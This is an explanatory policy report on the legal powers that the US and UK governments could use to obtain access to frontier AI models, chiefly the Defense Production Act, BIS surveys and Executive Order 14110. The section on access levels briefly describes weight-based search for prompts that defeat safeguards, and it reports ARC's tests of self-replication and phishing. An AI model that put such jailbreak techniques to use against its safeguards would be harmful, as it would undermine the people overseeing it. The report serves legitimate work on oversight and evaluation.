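# Legal powers the US and UK governments could use to obtain access to frontier AI models before late 2023

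## What governments could not see in 2023, and the kinds of access they wanted

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In 2023 the usual example was GPT-4, a language model from the American company OpenAI that produces text and computer code in response to typed requests. Officials in Washington and London had an interest in such models because the code they produce may help criminals as well as programmers. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had a law written to give officials access to these models, and a company could train and sell one without telling any government.

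GPT-4 shows how long a model could exist without governments seeing it. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document that accompanied the model. OpenAI released the model publicly on 14 March 2023, the date of Guzman's (2023) Fortune report, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. For the roughly seven months in between, OpenAI alone decided who could examine the model.

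Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that the government could not see advances in AI capabilities. They proposed a pilot scheme under which the leading developers would share information with the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence. ("Foundation model" was the common British term for a large general-purpose model.) *Regulating AI in the UK*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, also criticised how little information reached government and regulators. In the US, the legal research group LawAI later surveyed the statutes in force in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing powers might cover parts of it.

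OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In December the AI Council, a group of outside experts advising the UK government, sent ministers a memo urging rapid action to build national capability. GPT-4 came out before the council followed up in April 2023 with a briefing note, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). On 12 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models. The UK published its first official report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI on 26 October, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. GPT-4 had finished training fourteen months earlier. Four days after the report, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used a 1950 defense statute to require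 reports from developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Six levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from a single number in an email to a copy of the model. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, October 2023) investigated what kinds outside researchers needed. Most people now use terms that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adopted from software testing. With black-box access, a tester can put inputs in and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, and white-box access gives full access to them. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how a company built and deployed the model.

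An official can more easily think of access as six levels: facts about a training run, internal documents and test results, ordinary queries, queries with safeguards removed, the ability to fine-tune the model, and the model's weights. Suppose the official wants to know whether a new model would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

At a minimum, the official could ask how much computing power the developer is using for a training run, on what hardware, and with what data. These facts can help forecast the model's performance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to results from much smaller models. C is the computing power used in training, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. The constant c is the part of the loss that extra computing power does not remove, and a and b come from the fit.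 The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. With a similar method, and models trained on at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in a subset of HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions.

An official who knew the size of GPT-4's training run and had OpenAI's scaling curve could have estimated the model's skill at small programming tasks before training ended. The official would have learned that a better coding model was coming, but little about what an attacker could do with it, such as break into a network. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and even within HumanEval, GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group of problems. The public had even less information about GPT-4, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training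 method, citing competition and safety.

Internal documents and test results bring the official closer to an answer. The system card summarizes what such documents contain. Cybersecurity experts under contract to OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to take in at once, but that it did poorly at building exploits, which are programs that use a vulnerability to break into a system. It was effective at drafting realistic deceptive messages when a tester supplied background on the target. An official with the full reports would also see how the experts had worked, but could not test anything the developer had not thought to test.

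Disclosures also vary widely in detail. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) rank them from bare assertions about internal tests to complete reports with transcripts. Their example of a minimal disclosure is OpenAI's assurance to METR, an outside testing organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. They also warn that a developer who reports only results obtained with safeguards on can make a system look less dangerous than it would be once users bypassed them.

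Ordinary queries are the first level of access to the model itself, as distinct from information about it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for any audit, because the answers are concrete evidence about the system under examination. An official with query access can type in a request for attack code and read the reply. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests, and a refusal is hard to interpret because it shows only that the safeguard worked on one wording. The official still does not know what the model would produce for an attacker who found a better wording, and, as Casper and colleagues point out, there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

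Querying a model with its safeguards removed avoids the problem of refusals. The developer supplies a version without the training that makes it refuse, turns off the filters around it, or does both. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI compared "GPT-4-early", which was trained to follow instructions but had few safety measures, with "GPT-4-launch", the public product. When asked for a step-by-step method of laundering money undetected, the early version answered and the launch version declined. An official with access to the early version could ask for a working exploit and take a failure as some evidence that the model lacked the skill. Only the developer can provide this access, because it never sells such a version.

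A model's failure at a task is only some evidence that it lacks the ability, because it may need only a little more training to succeed. An official who could fine-tune GPT-4, which means training it further on chosen examples, could give it worked examples of exploits and see whether the weakness that OpenAI's contractors found went away. OpenAI had given early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. One of the tasks was a phishing attack on a particular person. ARC found these versions ineffective at autonomous replication, but it could not fine-tune them and never had the final model. According to OpenAI's system card, ARC would need to run experiments with both the final model and fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

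The terminology for fine-tuning access is unsettled. Casper and colleagues group fine-tuning with white-box techniques, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box when the tester supplies only the training examples. An official offered "grey-box access" would need to ask whether it included fine-tuning.

The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it. An official with a copy could test the model on government computers for as long as necessary, without the developer watching. With the weights, software can also search for prompts that defeat the safeguards by calculating which changes to an input push the model towards a forbidden answer. In the example, that search might find a way to get the model to write attack code that weeks of typing prompts by hand had missed.

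Governments seldom need to possess the weights for this, though. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement they call de facto white-box access, in which the tester can run any process on the model through the developer's systems but cannot copy it. In their comparison of techniques, this allows every test that full white-box access allows, and only copying the parameters requires full access. Holding the weights gives a government independence from the developer, but the government must then guard them, because thieves could target either copy. The weights also don't include the developer's documents. A tester with every parameter may still know nothing about the training data or the company's own results, so an official with the highest level of access might still have to ask for the documents at the lowest level.

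### Before release and after it

Once ChatGPT and GPT-4 were publicly available, an official could query them with an ordinary account and needed no legal power to do so. It was harder to get the same access, or more, before a company released a model. Testing after release can lead to better safeguards or a warning to the public, but by then attackers have access to the model too. If a developer publishes the weights, everyone, including officials, gets the highest level of access for free, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

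The drawback of early access is that the model keeps changing. According to OpenAI, the GPT-4 it released to the public could handle longer inputs and solve problems better than the versions ARC had tested, which had been held back partly by their limits in those areas. Officials who test too early may therefore clear a weaker model than the one released, but if they wait for the final version, they may have only days to test it. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had about a week.

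British ministers came to want testing before release most of all. The UK set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and its first task was to put in place the means to test new models before launch, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Sunak overstated the case that month when he claimed, as reported in City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*, that only the companies developing new models had tested their safety until then. OpenAI had brought in more than 50 outside experts for GPT-4, besides ARC. But OpenAI picked the experts and decided which versions they saw, so his complaint that testing lacked independence was partly fair.

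### Demands, promises and permission to release

Officials can use compulsory process or seek a voluntary commitment to get this access from a company that has not offered it. Compulsory process is a legal demand for information, such as a subpoena or an order, that a court can enforce. The recipient can dispute its scope or challenge it before a judge, but cannot lawfully ignore it. A voluntary commitment is a promise to cooperate. A company can make one quickly, and it can cover things that no statute mentions, including queries to an unreleased model. But the company controls the terms, and if it delivers late or provides less than the government expected, the government cannot enforce the promise in court unless it is also a contract.

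A power to obtain information is different from a power to approve or forbid release. The US Food and Drug Administration is a familiar example of the second kind. A company may not sell a new drug until the agency has approved it, so the company has every reason to hand over its evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined what oversight of foundation models could learn from that system. If officials only have the power to obtain information, the company has reason to hold it back. They have to ask for it, and the company can take its time answering and launch the model while they wait. Even if the answer showed that the model was good at cyberattacks, that would not by itself entitle officials to stop the launch.

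Sunak's government wanted information about frontier models but not the power to block them. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given on 26 October, he said that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", but that the UK would not "rush to regulate". US policy has remained similar, at least on paper. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, quotes a June 2026 executive order on frontier models that disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

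### Six questions for every power

An official in 2023 who was weighing up a statute, or a promise, needed answers to the same six questions.

1. Who may be asked? A power may reach any company or only certain industries, and a British power may not reach a developer whose staff and servers are in California.
2. What must officials show first? This might be a suspected breach of the law, a link to national defense, or nothing more than a wish to study a market.
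3. What may they demand? A right to documents and written answers covers training facts and test results. Whether it stretches to queries, fine-tuning or the weights depends on its wording.
4. How long does it take? GPT-4 offers a yardstick, with its seven months between the end of training and release.
5. What happens on refusal? The consequence may be a court order, a fine, some bad publicity, or nothing at all.
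6. Who in government may see the result? Confidentiality rules can confine an answer to the agency that asked for it, and the people able to judge a cyberattack risk may work somewhere else.

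## Requiring reports under the US Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct American industry for the national defense. LawAI ranked the DPA first among existing US powers for its likely usefulness in overseeing frontier models. Most of the Act is about getting things made. For example, Title I lets the government put its own contracts ahead of a company's other orders, and Title III lets it pay companies to expand production. Section 705 instead lets the government gather information by questioning companies and inspecting what they own, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking any law.

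The current text of section 705, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, allows the president to obtain information from "any person", require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. A demand must be "necessary or appropriate" to administering or enforcing the Act, but the president has discretion to decide whether it is. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of the industrial base, meaning the companies whose products and services the country would need for its defense.

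President Obama's Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated this power to the Department of Commerce, which passed it on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the bureau that also runs export controls. BIS could therefore have questioned an AI developer in 2023 without a new order from the White House. Officials elsewhere in government would have needed BIS to agree, but they could ask, because the bureau carries out many of its studies at the request of the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies.

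### From the survey letter to the courtroom

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly uses section 705 to run industrial base surveys, which are mandatory questionnaires governed by its regulation *15 CFR Part 702*. Suppose again that an official wants to know whether a new model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and would accept the results of the developer's own tests.

Before sending a survey, BIS has to define its scope and purpose and confirm that both fall within the DPA. The official would probably have to ask whether a model is secure and reliable enough for defense contractors to use, because whether it is dangerous is not obviously a question about defense production. BIS must also check that no federal agency or other authoritative source already has adequate data. The lack of data was easy to show in 2023, since OpenAI had disclosed so little about how it built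 GPT-4. A company might point to its published system card, but the card only summarizes test results.

The Paperwork Reduction Act adds a step that can take longer than the survey itself. Nobody has to answer a federal questionnaire unless it displays a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' paperwork. A new kind of questionnaire normally needs two rounds of public notice and then OMB's approval, which takes months and gives companies plenty of warning. BIS avoids most of this because it has a standing approval for surveys of critical industries and technologies, which it described in the Federal Register notice of its proposed rule for AI developers, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Most surveys under the approval ask about employment,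 supply chains, finances, production and research, and some add a few unusual questions to suit the industry. BIS intended to use the same approval for its AI reports, although questions about cyberattack tests would be very unusual. It estimated that the reports would take the new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year.

BIS then sends the companies a letter that explains the survey's aims and how the results will help the government, and sets a deadline. The questionnaire has no fixed template, so BIS can ask for whatever the study needs. An authorised company official must certify that the answers are complete and correct. If BIS asks for specific figures and the company sends only totals, BIS treats this as a failure to comply.

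Under Part 702, the duty to answer a survey overrides private non-disclosure agreements. For example, a developer that had hired outside experts to attack its model, and had agreed to keep their methods secret, would still have to describe those methods if the survey asked about them. The regulation applies to companies, universities, charities and any other organised group.

BIS has discretion to exempt an organisation that has no physical presence in the United States, has nothing to do with the technology under study, closed more than a year ago, or has been in business for less than a year. It can also exempt an organisation if answering would be impractical or take too much time. In most industries, the exemption for new businesses would excuse only minor firms, but a new AI company with enough money can train a large model within months. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, was less than a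 year old throughout 2023. Asking for an exemption does not suspend the deadline, however, so a young company would have to prepare its answers in case BIS refused. The same applies to requests for more time. Extensions are generally for no more than two weeks, though a company may ask for several in a row.

If a company does not answer, or answers inadequately, BIS can issue a subpoena for the same information. If the company defies the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply, and disobeying that order is contempt. Wilful failure to answer a survey is also a crime, punishable under section 705 by a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both.

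The fine, which Congress last raised from $1,000 in 1992, is too small to matter much to a large AI developer. Its executives would take the risk of prison more seriously. But prosecutors have to prove that the failure to comply was wilful, which is hard if the company keeps sending partial answers and asking for extensions. The threat works best against an outright refusal, which is unlikely from a company with good lawyers.

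BIS treats all survey answers as confidential. Nobody may disclose them unless the under secretary who heads the bureau determines that withholding them is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who leaks them faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

The statute's history suggests that this rule need not keep the answers to the official's cyberattack question from the government's own cyber experts. In 1953 Congress added a clause for the files of the Office of Price Stabilization, which had run wartime price controls. The clause restricted disclosure to the public "or to another Federal agency". Congress repealed it in 1992, and the general confidentiality rule contains no such words. Other departments commission many of the surveys, so BIS presumably shares at least some of what it learns with them, although it could provide only totals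 and withhold each company's answers.

### Whether an inspection could include a test

A questionnaire can give officials facts and documents, but it does not let them use the model. But Section 705 also covers inspection of a company's "premises or property", and an official who wanted to query or test an unreleased model could try to argue that this wording allows it.

An official could argue that a model's weights are files belonging to the developer, and so are arguably its property, and that inspecting property can reasonably include seeing it work. An inspector who wanted to know what a machine tool could do would ask someone to switch it on, and would learn almost nothing about a model from reading its billions of numbers. The 2003 amendment supports this argument a little, because it refers to assessing the "capabilities" of the industrial base. If AI models are part of that base,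 assessing it means finding out what they can do. The official could also point to section 706, which lets the government ask a court for an injunction, or any other order, to enforce compliance with the Act, and is broad enough to cover an inspection.

The developer's lawyers would have several good replies. The list in section 705 runs from "books, records, and other writings" to premises and property, which suggests an audit or a site inspection. Inspecting a model is different from running it for weeks on the developer's computers, probably with help from the developer's staff. The section's enforcement clause also fits documents and witnesses much better than experiments, because when someone disobeys a subpoena, the court may order them to testify, produce documents, or both.

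Part 702 restates the power of inspection in its introduction, but its procedures cover only surveys and other requests for information. The Act requires regulations ensuring that officials define the scope and purpose of an inspection before carrying it out. A company could therefore argue that BIS must write inspection rules before inspecting it, and writing them can take longer than the time between training a model and releasing it.

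The case for taking away a copy of the weights is weaker still. Section 705 authorises inspection but does not mention seizure. It also lets people keep their records where they normally keep them if they supply a certified copy or agree with the government on a statement of what the records contain. If weights count as records, a developer could offer such a statement and insist that any inspection happen on its own premises.

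A more promising approach would be for the official to write the test and the company to run it. BIS could require a report on how the model responded to a list of prompts, with and without its safeguards. The company would object that the power covers information it already has, not experiments it has yet to perform. But BIS surveys sometimes ask for forecasts, which companies have to produce for the survey, so this distinction is less clear than it seems. The company could also seek an exemption because the work would take too long. Even if it had to comply, this would be a poor substitute for using the model directly, because a tester normally reads one answer before deciding what to type next, and each new round of prompts would need another formal request.

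On balance, the Act's text gives solid support for demanding reports, some support for demanding that a company run specified tests, and only a debatable basis for government testers to use the model themselves. A cautious lawyer in 2023 would have relied on the words "information" and "reports", and mentioned "property" only as a bargaining point.

### One-off surveys, and none on AI since 1994

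Before October 2023, BIS used section 705 mainly to study industries with a clear connection to defense. LawAI's example is an assessment of supply chains for information and communications technology, which BIS finished in February 2022. BIS had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994.

In each of these studies, companies described their position at one moment, BIS wrote its assessment, and the duty to report ended. The questions usually covered what an industry could produce and whether its capacity was shrinking, and had little to do with how a criminal might use the product. Still, the power, the regulation and the standing paperwork approval were all in place when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. BIS could have surveyed the leading developers that spring, but the president didn't tell the Commerce Department to act until more than seven months after the release.

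### Executive Order 14110 and the survey of January 2024

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and was useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

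It is hard to know whether a model meets that last condition before someone has built and tested it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. The reporting duty applied to training runs of more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

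In September 2024 BIS wrote in the Federal Register that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the main threshold. It estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. GPT-4 had been on sale for eighteen months by then and was presumably below the threshold. The order was aimed at the next generation of models. Section 705 itself has no compute threshold, so an official in mid-2023 who wanted to know about GPT-4 could have set a lower threshold than the order's.

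Companies above the threshold had to report any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to identify who owned and held their models' weights and describe the security around those weights. They also had to provide the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and the steps they had taken in response. The government could ask for other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security.

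The order therefore required developers to tell officials who had the weights and what red-team tests had found, but not to give them a copy of the weights or let them prompt the model. Officials would have learned a good deal about cyberattack capabilities, because BIS specifically wanted results on finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. It also wanted results on biological weapons, the use of software to influence events, and whether a model could copy itself. But BIS described the requirement as covering testing "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested its model's hacking skills would have had no results to report.

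BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. LawAI found social media posts by the Commerce Department, from 29 January at the latest, announcing that companies now had to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results", but the department had published no details of what it was asking. 88 days is quick for a government agency, but it doesn't include the time the companies needed to answer.

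In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the survey permanent. Every quarter, a company above the thresholds would email BIS the training runs and clusters it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete response, and 7 days to clarify anything still unclear. A company could stop reporting only after stating for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to declare.

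Unlike a single survey, this would have let officials learn of a large training run months before it began and ask for new test results every quarter until the model came out. The developer would still have kept the model itself.

BIS never finalised the proposed rule, which it had written to carry out Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed the rule's purpose but did not change section 705, Part 702 or the delegation to the Commerce Department. BIS could still survey AI developers, though it was no longer instructed to. It has continued to survey other industries. In November 2026 it announced with the Pentagon that it would survey about 500 manufacturing organisations on what was holding back 3D printing for defense, according to a listing on Newsroom America.

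### The dispute over legality

Biden's use of the DPA drew objections from Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups. Nobody had sued when LawAI surveyed the legal powers, and Biden's executive order was revoked a year after the first questionnaires went out. Any future demand on AI developers under section 705 would face the same objections.

Critics mainly argued that the DPA is a law for increasing production and that Biden was using it to restrict an industry. A LawAI analysis called this argument legally dubious, and it is a weak objection to section 705 because a reporting requirement doesn't limit what a company can build or sell. A stronger objection is that section 705 covers only information needed to administer or enforce the DPA. If the real purpose was to protect the public from dangerous AI, critics could argue that the reports had nothing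 to do with the Act.

BIS argued in the Federal Register that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI and would want to use the most capable models. It said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, in case it had to encourage more companies to do so. The government also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use, where a mistake could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also had to prepare the defense industry for the possibility that foreign adversaries or terrorists would use the models.

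Most of that reasoning fits easily within the Act, but the final argument, which supports asking about biological weapons and cyberattacks, is harder to justify. BIS claimed that test results on these subjects would show whether the government should invest in countermeasures or in better protection against theft. The Act's definition of national defense helps BIS's case because it includes homeland security and any directly related activity.

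Some critics object to the definition itself. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" has turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. This fairly describes how far the Act has moved from its origins. It is harder to sustain as a legal argument, because Congress did much of the expanding itself by amending the definition several times, and a court asked to block a survey would have to apply the definition that Congress enacted.

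Critics also pointed out that AI was not a national emergency, but section 705 does not require one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill before the House would let the president use Title I, another part of the Act, only in a declared emergency or disaster. That change would be unnecessary if the Act already applied only in emergencies.

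The length of the reporting duty is a more serious issue. BIS's surveys had always collected information at a single point in time, but Executive Order 14110 required reports "on an ongoing basis". LawAI called this unusual but did not call it unlawful. The government could reply that section 705 allows the president to require "reports" and "the keeping of such records", by regulation as well as by subpoena, and that these words fit a continuing duty at least as well as a single one. The government probably has the better case on the wording alone, but it has no precedent, and a judge might ask why an agency first claimed this power more than seventy years after Congress passed the Act.

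LawAI also cites President George H. W. Bush's objection, when Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, to using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on the industrial base. Bush thought this would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. LawAI notes that his remark is not binding, but takes it as evidence that Biden's peacetime use of the power was aggressive by historical standards. The 2003 amendment makes the remark less useful to critics, because Congress added industrial base studies to section 705 without limiting them to wartime.

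These objections are much stronger against the permanent reporting system than against a single survey. If an official had asked BIS in the summer of 2023 to question a few developers once about models they had already trained, the official would have followed a familiar practice under an express provision of the statute. The official would still have had to show a connection to defense, but would not have had to defend an open-ended duty to report.

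### Expiry and renewal

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. The renewal in force in 2023 ran until 30 September 2025. The Act lapsed in October 2025, for the first time since 1990–91, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. In November, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defense authorization act then extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, updated 2026).

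Congress extended the DPA before that date, but only by about ten weeks, to 11 December 2026. The clause extending it was part of a stopgap spending bill and appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

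The DPA Modernization Act, which would limit Title I to emergencies, would also renew the DPA until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but in mid-August it still had no counterpart in the Senate. Congress could instead put another extension into the annual defense bill, as it did in 2025. In mid-November, after the midterm elections, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defense bill's future as uncertain.

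The president may use section 705 while the DPA is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". On this reading, if the Act expired on 11 December 2026, BIS could keep demanding information until December 2028.

A company that did not want to answer could argue that the power to question it had expired, because section 705 is one of the Act's temporary provisions. The Congressional Research Service lists four sections that do not expire with the rest of the Act, and section 705 is not among them. The government would reply that this reading would leave the two-year period with no effect, and that Congress must have intended it to have one.

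The government's reading seems better, but it may not help much with a new survey of AI developers. Any demand must still serve the administration or enforcement of the DPA, and there is less to administer once the Act's other powers have expired. The two years are most useful for investigating how companies behaved while the Act was in force. Section 706 preserves those older cases in any event, so a developer that ignored a lawful demand before the expiry date could still be sued or prosecuted afterwards.

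## US powers to compel supply of a model or restrict its release

An official in 2023 who wanted to use an unreleased model, rather than just read reports about it, could look beyond section 705 to two other kinds of US law. One kind lets the government make a company supply something. The other lets it stop a company from selling something, usually to foreigners, and a developer that needs permission to sell might let officials test its model in return. All these laws were in force in 2023, but nobody in government used them then to obtain a frontier model. In 2026 the Trump administration threatened Anthropic with a law of the first kind and restricted it under one of the second, and the results give some idea of how useful such powers would have been in 2023.

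### Priority orders, compelled contracts and allocation

Title I of the DPA gives the president three powers over suppliers. The most familiar is the power to make a company fill a government contract before its other orders. An agency does this with a "rated order", a contract marked DO or DX. The company must fill DO orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before both. Six agencies hold the Title I powers under President Obama's 2012 executive order, and BIS runs the rating system. LawAI notes that federal agencies used rated orders during the Covid-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators on the government's timetable.

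A rated order would require an AI developer to give the government priority over other customers for a service the developer already sells. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, regards this use as well established because agencies regularly buy software and IT services through such orders.

The president can also require a company to accept a contract it does not want, if he finds the company capable of performing it. Finally, he can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The government used allocation in the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. Rozenshtein draws on research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that governments had barely used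 allocation since then. Courts have therefore had little chance to decide how far the power extends.

### A rated order for an unreleased model

Suppose that in January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, a Pentagon office had learned of the model and sent OpenAI a rated order for query access so that the office's cyber experts could ask the model for attack code.

The order would have to be a genuine purchase, with a price and a description of the service. Buying access has an advantage over a section 705 survey because the buyers would test the model and see its answers themselves. They would also have little trouble showing a link to national defense. According to guidance cited by LawAI from the committee that coordinates the use of Title I, agencies may use Title I to protect against cyberattacks.

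OpenAI's lawyers would have turned to 15 CFR 700.13(c), a regulation that allows a company to reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. GPT-4 was not on sale in January 2023, so there were no other orders for a rated order to take priority over.

The Pentagon's best reply would have been to define the service broadly, arguing that OpenAI already sold access to its language models over the internet and that GPT-4 was the next version of that service. It could have added that OpenAI had already let outside testers use GPT-4. OpenAI could have answered that the testers were helping with its own tests and had not bought anything. A judge might also have worried that, on the Pentagon's reading, the government could order the unfinished next version of any product.

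The same regulation lets a company refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A developer's ordinary terms would probably forbid asking the model for malicious code, as the cyber experts wanted to do. They would have needed OpenAI to waive its terms as well as supply the model early.

Both exceptions apply only by default, so the Commerce Department could have directed OpenAI to accept the order. The argument would then have been about the Act rather than the regulation. The government would have pointed out that OpenAI was plainly capable of answering queries. It could also have cited the view of the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security that companies can be made to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly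 and did not. Rozenshtein adds that under the "major questions doctrine" courts are sceptical when an agency claims a vast power from unclear wording. One order for test access is a small claim of power, but the government would want to use the same reading of the Act against every other developer.

The official's case would weaken with each higher level of access. OpenAI was about to start selling ordinary queries to GPT-4, so an order for those would only have brought a sale forward. It had no plans to sell the model without its safeguards, or to sell the weights, so an order for either would have required it to supply something outside its business.

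OpenAI would probably not have refused outright, because violating the DPA carries criminal penalties. Rozenshtein, citing the lawyer Charlie Bullock, expects a company in this position to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days. The Pentagon office might have had GPT-4 for a few days before a judge stopped the testing, or for the full two months.

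### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The arguments about Title I came closest to being tested in February 2026, in a dispute over a model that the Pentagon already had. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

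Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth warned that if it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

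The next day, Rozenshtein distinguished two demands that Hegseth might be making. If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was ordering an existing product on new terms, since the weights and capabilities would stay the same. The allocation power, which refers to "such conditions", seems to fit that demand. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of what it sells, and that nobody can buy Claude without them. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government, but he agreed with Bullock that neither side was certain to win.

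A Pentagon demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safety restrictions would be much more like a demand for a new product. The government could still argue that the DPA applies, because its definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. But Rozenshtein compares such a demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one magistrate judge refused to order. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a weaker basis than the DPA. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled First Amendment question, because a court might treat a developer's training decisions as expression.

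An unreleased model falls between these two cases. In January 2023 OpenAI already had both GPT-4 and the early version with few safety measures, but it sold neither. The test in the regulation is whether a company supplies an item, and a finished model that the company has kept to itself fails that test, as does a model it has yet to train. On this point, a developer in 2023 would have had a stronger case against handing over an unreleased model than Anthropic had in 2026 against dropping its contractual limits.

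No court decided these questions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth carried out his other threat. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that a DPA order would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, the opposite of a risk to it.

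The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts (Wiley Connect, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*). On 27 August a California court held the first designation unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic was considering a further challenge, and Axios expected the government to appeal the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

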